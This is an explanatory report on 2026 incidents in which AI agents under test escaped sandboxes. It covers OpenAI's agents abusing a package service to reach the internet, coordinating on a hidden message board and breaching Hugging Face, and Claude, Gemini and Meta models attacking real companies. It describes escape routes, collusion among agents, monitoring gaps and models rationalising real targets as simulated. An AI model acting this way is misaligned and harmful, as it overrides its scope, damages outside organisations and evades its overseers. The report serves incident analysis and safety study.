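# Sandbox failures in AI testing: isolated mistakes or an early warning?

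## What is a sandbox, and what counts as its failure?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act across many steps on its own (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). It reads its task, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and acts again. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach and change. AI developers train and test agents in sandboxes because agents write and run code that no person has checked.

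In 2026 this arrangement failed several times, and the failures affected outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which agents in a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own test records and found intrusions into three organisations. Soon afterwards the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people online. Some observers see these as separate mistakes that ordinary fixes can address, while others see a warning that developers must contain autonomous AI differently.

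### Why developers use sandboxes

Sandboxes are older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020), a set of university lecture notes, describes them as controlled environments for code from doubtful sources, such as a game by an unknown developer. Security researchers also use them to watch how malicious software behaves. Web browsers once automatically downloaded programs written in the language Java and ran them in a sandbox. According to the notes, this sandbox looked simple to build, but more than twenty years of bugs followed.

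An agent is harder to contain than an ordinary untrusted program, which does what its author wrote, because an agent can examine its surroundings and try something else when a first attempt fails. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which introduced the institute's free software for agent tests, testers cannot know in advance which tools the model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

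In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and the testing software passes the model's commands into the sandbox and executes them there. So an "escape" usually means that the model's actions have reached further than the testers intended, not that the model has copied itself to another computer.

Developers need sandboxes for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Every attempt at a computer task needs a machine to run on, and OpenAI gave each run its own isolated environment.

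A released product has further protections, called production safeguards. They include the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), classifiers that detect and block dangerous activity, and other models that review an agent's actions. Capability tests often run without these safeguards because, if a classifier stops an agent halfway through an attack, the tester learns little about what the model could have done. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all give this reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that testing this way is safe only if the test environment keeps the agent contained.

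That condition makes a large difference. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, it found that the production system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Switching these safeguards off does not remove every protection, though. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents still had their safety training.

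### The parts of a sandbox

The innermost part is a container or a virtual machine. A container walls off a group of programs but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. It starts quickly and uses few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can give those programs access to the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A University of Cambridge guide for software developers describes a product that puts coding agents in small virtual machines for this reason. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* is blunter: "Containers don't contain". AISI's toolkit supports both, and reserves virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation, for high-risk tests.

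The network boundary around the machine controls outbound access, meaning the routes by which something inside can send requests out, directly or through another service. A tester can close every route, allow only listed addresses, or leave the internet open. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lets testers make this choice for each test on its testing platform.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork, a desktop agent that had to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outsider showed that a malicious file could induce Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The boundary let the documents through because the address was on its list of permitted addresses. Anthropic concluded that allowing access to an address also allows the use of every function available there.

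Most sandboxes also need some supporting services. An agent that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made components that programs depend on, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach a package service that it hosted internally. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called the whole arrangement "highly isolated". In one sense it was, since the agents were permitted to connect only to that service, but the service itself had internet access to fetch packages. Even a very narrow opening can reveal information. AISI once blocked all external access except internal relays to language models and asked an agent to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and mapped part of the institute's cloud infrastructure.

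Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. They are safest outside the sandbox, because an agent cannot steal a credential that never enters it. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credential for the package service, and found that agents used it to leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw.

Logging, the last part, stops nothing by itself, but it determines how soon people discover a failure. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but the company only discovered them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Business customers of Cowork complained to Anthropic that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Claude.

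### Three kinds of failure

A sandbox failure happens whenever an agent being tested or trained acts on systems that its environment should have kept it from reaching. These failures differ in how the boundary failed.

Sometimes the agent breaks a boundary that was working. For example, an agent might have to speed up a database in a sandbox with no internet connection. After making no progress, it could discover an unknown flaw in the software that separates it from the host computer, take control of the host and copy a finished answer from there. In that case, the engineers set up the sandbox as they intended, but the barrier was too weak to contain the agent. OpenAI's July incident was of this kind, with agents exploiting zero-days, flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about.

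In other cases the boundary is missing because someone misconfigured the sandbox. Suppose an agent must send reminders to fictional customers through a mail server that should deliver nothing. If an engineer has mistakenly copied the live server's settings, the messages go to real people even though the agent hasn't broken through any barrier. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

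An agent can also exceed its assigned scope while using access it was legitimately given. For example, an agent allowed to read documentation on the web might join a public forum under a false name and persuade a volunteer to hand over private code. No technical barrier prevents this, and the only limit is the testers' idea of the task. The AISI case is of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not foreseen that they would use it against real people.

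AISI says this was not a sandbox escape, and on a narrow definition it is right, because no agent tried to break through to the institute's other systems. The software developer Willison (2026) nevertheless introduced the report on his blog with the words "It happened again." Which definition to use depends on the question. Since no agent attacked the sandbox's barriers, the case doesn't show how strong they are, but it is good evidence about whether tests endanger outsiders, and leaving it out would understate that danger.

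The distinction also matters when choosing a fix. Anthropic had no barrier in place to strengthen, and AISI had opened its internet connection on purpose, so a check for stray connections would not have helped it.

### An early case: o1 in 2024

OpenAI (2024) described a small forerunner in the system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the model. The company was testing o1-preview, an early version, on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. A bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure stopped the target container from starting, so the task was impossible as designed. The model searched the network for the missing target and found a management interface for the machine that ran the containers. A misconfiguration had left the interface exposed. The model used it to find the broken container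 and briefly tried to repair it. It then started a new copy with altered instructions and read the flag from the log.

OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from a model, and pointed out that its security had never depended on that boundary. Yet in the same passage, OpenAI said the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and access. When o1-preview could not reach its goal as set, it acquired more access and used it.

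At the time, there was little reason to see the incident as more than a bug. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. A version of about the same ability got twelve attempts at each challenge and solved 43% of the high-school-level challenges, 7.3% of the professional ones and none at college level. OpenAI reported in its December 2024 card for the finished o1 that it had not seen the behaviour again on its cybersecurity tasks.

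Far more serious cases have followed. In July 2026, agents that were stuck on their tasks took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems. The resemblance to 2024 is striking but weak evidence on its own, because people look back for early anecdotes that fit.

### Two readings and what they predict

On the isolated-mistake reading, each failure had its own ordinary cause, and repairing that cause is enough. Of the developers, Anthropic came closest to this view, judging its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) But it conceded that the line is not sharp and asked for tighter security in all such tests, so it does not fully accept this reading. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, written for the security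 firm Kudelski Security, Hamiel (2026) granted that AI had made real advances in offensive security but urged his excited colleagues to keep things in perspective. There are good reasons for the isolated-mistake reading. Unpatched flaws and wrong settings were common in computing long before agents existed, and engineers know how to deal with them. Anthropic's three incidents also involved only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

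On the early-warning reading, the failures share causes that will grow as models become more capable, so containment practice has to change. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) put this view in its headline the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot" in August. AISI wrote of "a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention". The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expected "more incidents of this type". iximiuz Labs, which teaches container technology, was surprised by how good agents already are at finding chains of flaws, though not greatly surprised that flaws can be chained together.

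The developers' own labels deserve some caution, because a fault in the harness reflects less badly on Claude than a fault in Claude would, and a warning addressed to the world spreads responsibility beyond OpenAI. It is better to ask what we would expect to see if each reading were correct.

One test is whether causes recur across organisations. If the failures are isolated mistakes, their causes should be as varied as those of ordinary software faults, apart from overlaps explained by something like a shared supplier. If they are an early warning, the same few causes should turn up at organisations with little in common. The result depends heavily on how broadly one describes a cause. Nearly every incident is unique when described by its individual flaw, but nearly all are alike when the cause is given as "the agent kept going when it should have stopped". A fair comparison has to describe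 causes at a level where somebody could make a repair.

The two readings also differ on whether repairs will hold. If the causes are ordinary, fixing them should end the failures, at least in that environment, but if the deeper cause is a capable agent searching for any way through, it should try another route when one is closed. OpenAI repaired its package service in early July 2026, and agents were back on the internet within days. That favours the early-warning reading, although the repair may have been incomplete, which would fit the isolated-mistakes reading.

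The two readings also differ on severity. If sandbox failures are isolated mistakes, the damage depends on what happened to be within reach, and a more capable model won't necessarily do more. If they are an early warning, the same gap will lead to worse results as models improve. Anthropic has explained that the trend could go either way, because more capable models make fewer blunders but are better at finding paths that nobody thought to block. In its own three incidents, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped on its own. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases, but they do show that skill at breaking in and willingness to stop can change separately from one model to the next, so a measure of damage alone would mix the two.

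## What happened when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of the 2026 failures. Hugging Face gave its account in July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that ends with a list of events timed to the minute, and an independent team published its findings the same day. The three accounts agree on the outline, but each covers a different part of the events, many of which took place before July.

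The test behind the July events was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a flag. Most of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use.

### April or May?

The start date depends on which incident one counts as the first. The technical report begins on 8 May, when an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet that relied on linked documents. The agent tried to make OpenAI's package service fetch the documents, failed, and left a stray file behind. OpenAI's blog post begins its timeline on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the package service asking any other agent that had the file to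 upload it.

The list at the end of the same report goes back further, to 20 April, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the service. OpenAI doesn't say what the file was for, and the earliest attempt to get out that it describes was on 8 May, so accounts that date the first probing to April slightly overstate the evidence. There may also have been earlier activity elsewhere, because 20 April is only the earliest date OpenAI has confirmed for one installation of the service in 2026.

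One of the May agents was working on a spreadsheet and the other was trying to get a protein database. Neither was taking a hacking test. On 13 May a third agent, which did have permission to browse the web, looked for the same database file on Hugging Face. It tried a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed on the internet. Meanwhile other agents found the notes on the package service and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board.

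By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the package service. That evening, agents in an unrelated piece of research used strangers' exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small relay program there to pass on their web requests. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has found no connection between the two.

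### The first takeover and its repair

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the package service by exploiting a flaw in how it checked access tokens. They created accounts for themselves and installed scripts that let them run commands on the service. Over the next week, they traded commands, results and credentials on the message board.

The traffic grew until the service failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found the unauthorised accounts and scripts. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuild happened to erase the message board.

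After the repair, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

OpenAI says the agents got out again through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. The repair had closed the original hole, but the agents could still reach the same service, and that service could still reach the internet. The research model had also been in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed, so erasing the board did not erase what the model had learned. An engineer who saw the failures as isolated mistakes could still point out that OpenAI had not yet tried the ordinary repair of cutting the service off from the internet.

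### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the following days. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining records. They saw one record from late June, of the agent believed to have first gained administrator rights. The other runs they examined all started at about 21:00 on 7 July or later, and 21:00 was only three hours before agents got back onto the internet.

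They traced the main message board to an agent with an impossible task. Some ExploitGym tasks contain a flaw that cannot be used to get the flag, and this agent had worked out that its task was one of them. On the evening of 8 July, it asked for help by creating a folder on the package service with the request as its name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent used the package service to get around them. Other agents broke into an application that required no login, run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from. They also found a leaked password for an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only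 "Organization 1", and used the account to store files.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it held material that would help them pass the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and the Hugging Face server that processed it returned its own internal settings, including credentials. At 16:07 that day, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. By early on 13 July they had joined the company's private network and were copying its source code.

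*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the intrusion because it includes the stage in which the agents prepared the attack on other people's machines.

The attack slackened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process killed the runs, but they could not establish which one. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it can't have stopped the runs in response. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The damage might have been worse had the stopped runs continued, which is a reason not to treat the severity of the incident as a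 measure of what the agents could do.

### How many agents took part?

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the main message board, but about 1,200 did between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

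The counts are fairly solid. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of messages against the agents' own records and concluded that their data included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. Their account of who did what, and why, is less certain, because there was far too much text for three people to read and they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. The copies made mistakes that took some time to catch and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it misled them.

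Their remit did not cover the events during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the extent of the security damage. For the first two, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

### The damage

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform, along with dozens of keys to other firms' services. They also moved some private data, partly encrypted, into public datasets on Hugging Face. One agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but it never became part of the company's software.

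Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is shorter and milder. It reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. These statements don't contradict OpenAI's longer list, since Hugging Face wrote only days after the attack and OpenAI almost six weeks later.

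The agents affected other parties too. They had full control inside the Modal customer's application, although Modal says they did not breach its own platform. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, from a Hugging Face user's account. OpenAI found no evidence of harm at Organization 1 beyond the use of one customer's account. JFrog had to repair its product, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

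The agents held production credentials for databases and source code, so they could have destroyed or altered a great deal. Nothing in either company's account suggests that they did. They were looking for information about a test, which is little reassurance because an agent with a different aim could have used the same access just as well.

### The attack on OpenAI, and the discovery

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 13 July they stole the key that the package service used to sign its administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones. They left the key material and the forging code in the service's storage, where other agents found them six days later. These agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. They used the key material and code to regain administrator access, then took control of a research cluster. They read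 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and opened connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Most of the damage to the cluster happened during those five and a half hours.

OpenAI still did not know that it was connected to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it had asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have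 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, using language models to sift its security logs. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the material looked like an attack. They switched to a freely downloadable model that they could run on their own machines. They still could not tell which model was behind the intrusion, and they reported it to law enforcement.

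OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes its description of "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's own dates support this. Other AI executives were pressing for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. A conference talk in early August gave a fuller timeline, and the report followed on 26 August.

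### The signals that came first

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The table lists the signals that reached someone at OpenAI, including two that came after the intrusion but before anyone stopped the agents.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
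| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym agents | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The outage, then evidence of an administrator-level takeover | Incident responders | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
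| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked about effects on its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials | Incident responders | They began stopping the runs that day |

The most important signal was the alert of 27 June. It was easy to explain away, since agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks. But the responders investigated and established that the agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. These were the two main elements of the intrusion that followed two weeks later, in July.

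According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it again in June. They treated the takeover as a break-in at one service and repaired that service. If they had known about the board and understood it, they would have had reason to ask whether these agents should run again at all.

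Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI would probably have patched the service and restarted the tests, as it did in July, and the second flaw would still have been there. A stop would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for somebody to connect the May and June observations.

OpenAI also missed a signal in the agents' written reasoning, because its chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads that reasoning automatically, did not cover these tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors knowing what happened in this case. An alert also only brings a problem to a person's attention, and the run continued after one did so on 27 June.

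### "Warning shot" and "outlier scenario"

OpenAI's blog post calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Its technical report, published the same day, attributes the agents' behaviour to "an outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Those events were impossible tasks, models that kept working at them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

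The first description applies to capable agents in general. If they can now get around technical controls wherever safeguards are weak, more incidents will follow at OpenAI and elsewhere unless the safeguards change. The commitments in the blog post are similarly broad. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It says it will pace its work on capabilities when safeguards need to catch up. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the post.

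Calling the incident an "outlier scenario" commits OpenAI to much less, but the company isn't acting as though it believes that description. If three unusual things had to coincide, removing any one of them should make a repeat unlikely, and there would be little reason to expect the same trouble in other settings. Yet OpenAI's plan in the same report calls for several independent layers of protection, on the assumption that an attack may compromise any single machine or service. OpenAI also treats the incident as a lesson for the whole industry.

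The two phrases are partly compatible. The "outlier" passage is about why the models misbehaved, while "warning shot" mostly refers to what they were able to do once they had, and a rare event can reveal a widespread ability. But they differ on how often to expect such behaviour, and also on blame. In the report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post they "should have", and only the second wording is an admission that people ought to have acted on what they saw.

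OpenAI's own evidence weakens the "outlier" account. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so hopeless tasks were a normal part of this test. OpenAI had also trained its models to be persistent. The models had begun improvising message boards in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. Several people at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had shown a general tendency to build such boards since then. The scale was new in July, and "rare" may be a fair word for 700 agents attacking one company together. But "unexpected" is harder to defend, given what the on-call responders had already worked out on 27 June.

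## Which other sandbox failures are on record?

Other developers have had similar failures, which makes OpenAI's claim that the July attack was an outlier harder to accept. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made its role public. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and in August it found a fourth. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular. Anthropic alerted the firm on 27 July, and within days Irregular was telling other customers that their models had done similar things. OpenAI, Meta and Google have each confirmed a case.

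These break-ins were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, and in all of them the boundary was missing rather than broken.

### Claude's four incidents

Each incident began as a capture-the-flag exercise. The prompts wrongly said there was no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's long assessment of the four cases, published in early September, revises the July account in several places.

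In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the business's users, copied chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the business's server no longer responded. The model attacked the same business in three other runs of the test.

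Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a different fictional company. It read that an employee regularly installed a particular software package, found that no such package existed, and decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Claude used credentials leaked by one of those fifteen systems to enter a security company's live database.

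Anthropic now believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them for malware. That makes the harm less serious than if ordinary users had installed the package. Few other people had any reason to install it, because its name came from a made-up scenario.

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target was a machine that the test environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the machine disappeared, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets looking for it and broke into one company's web application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped the attack after recognising the name of a real company.

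The fourth and oldest incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to end it, but the command for giving up did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its budget of tokens, the units in which developers measure text.

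Anthropic is less worried by this case than by the others, largely because Claude kept trying to stop. An experiment on the third incident suggests that a working way to quit would have made a large difference. Researchers replayed that run and told the research model how to abandon a broken task without penalty. It quit every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The January case also shows that finding failures depends on how the records are searched. Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to search the records and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found them only while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This far wider search found no further case of similar or worse severity, but milder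 cases may remain, and the reviewer was again a version of Claude.

### Did Claude take its targets for part of the exercise?

In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" when the main evidence was what Claude had said about itself. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

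The phrase "part of the exercise" also covers two different beliefs. A model might think its target is a fake built for the test, or a real company that has agreed to take part. Opus 4.7 mostly held the second view. When researchers paused its run at various points to question it, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to enter the system 75% of the time. But when they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded in every case that nobody had.

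Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but it also expressed doubts. While trying to register with PyPI, it wrote that the site's protections seemed like "the REAL internet", then dismissed the idea one step later. Anthropic tested how clear the signs had been by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written that it was dealing with real systems only three times.

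Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access, and anyone who had would read ambiguous signs differently. Mythos 5's behavior when researchers made the signs clearer is harder to excuse. It admitted more often that its target might be real but went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its plan to upload the package to the real registry only when an added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

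The research model investigated the question more thoroughly. It ran tests, reasoned at length and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later decided to stop, which had been the most encouraging fact in Anthropic's July report. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but in most of its reasoning it assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise.

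The two beliefs need different fixes. A truthful statement about internet access might have helped Mythos 5 and the research model, since both stopped attacking real targets when they read a plain statement that those targets were real. It would have done little for Opus 4.7, which already knew, but that model stopped completely when researchers added a note that access was prohibited.

### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

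Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, tests AI models for security risks before their release. Investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Because it supplies several of the largest developers, one fault could reach all of them.

Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) described it publicly on 4 August. The circumstances closely match those of Opus 4.7. The models were looking for hidden information at a fictional company whose name happened to match a real domain. One of them mistook the real website for part of the simulation, exploited a basic flaw in it, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but the audit was continuing.

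Meta disclosed its case a day later and gave less detail. In a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026), the company said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Mann gives a fuller account in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Only one of them, who is unnamed, said the model had changed the other company's internal systems, which would make this one of the more harmful cases. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had confirmed neither the name nor the fuller account. A letter on the website of the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless presents the name as part of Meta's disclosure.

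The public learned in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. One of the companies had the same name as the fictional company in the test, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to the summary of the Journal's report in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Searches for that name also led Gemini to public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter two more systems. It reportedly took no information from any of the three companies (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

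Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, so Google knew for about seven weeks before it said anything publicly. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and the company saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had believed the websites were within the scope of the test. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes her as saying that Google made sure the three companies knew and that it worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

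Gemini stopped only after it had got in. That is better than carrying on, but it is strange to call it a working safety check. Adkins's remark about what the model believed is also the kind of claim that Anthropic made in July and later withdrew. Gemini did stop in all three cases, which is better evidence than the single stop by Anthropic's research model. Replaying the runs, as Anthropic did, would show how reliably Gemini stops.

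### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that these disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, which arose from a single test scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known domain that used it. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the model's target, and in nearly all runs the models stayed within those addresses.

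This explains the Opus 4.7 case, OpenAI's case and at least one of Google's break-ins, but not the rest of Anthropic's record. According to Anthropic, its first three incidents each came from a different fictional scenario, and the January incident came from another challenge. Mythos 5 did not confuse a real company with its target, and it harmed a security firm without knowing it existed. Every case involved an internet connection, and closing it would have prevented all of the break-ins. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, which would have prevented some of them.

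Irregular's post also helps explain why nobody noticed for so long. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Because the models in them are supposed to attack things, ordinary security monitoring flags most of their legitimate activity, which makes real attacks hard to pick out. The real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its July report, the two it reached had not detected the intrusions. PyPI did catch the malicious package, but it is a service built to look for them.

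The four developers that reported the same sort of failure within two months shared a supplier. One open connection at that firm could have produced every case, so these cases count for little more than one in judging whether similar faults occur at unrelated organisations.

The developers' figures add up to nine organisations (four for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta), but that total almost certainly counts at least one company more than once. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts there that seemed to have been created by earlier visitors, which Anthropic suspects were other AI agents.

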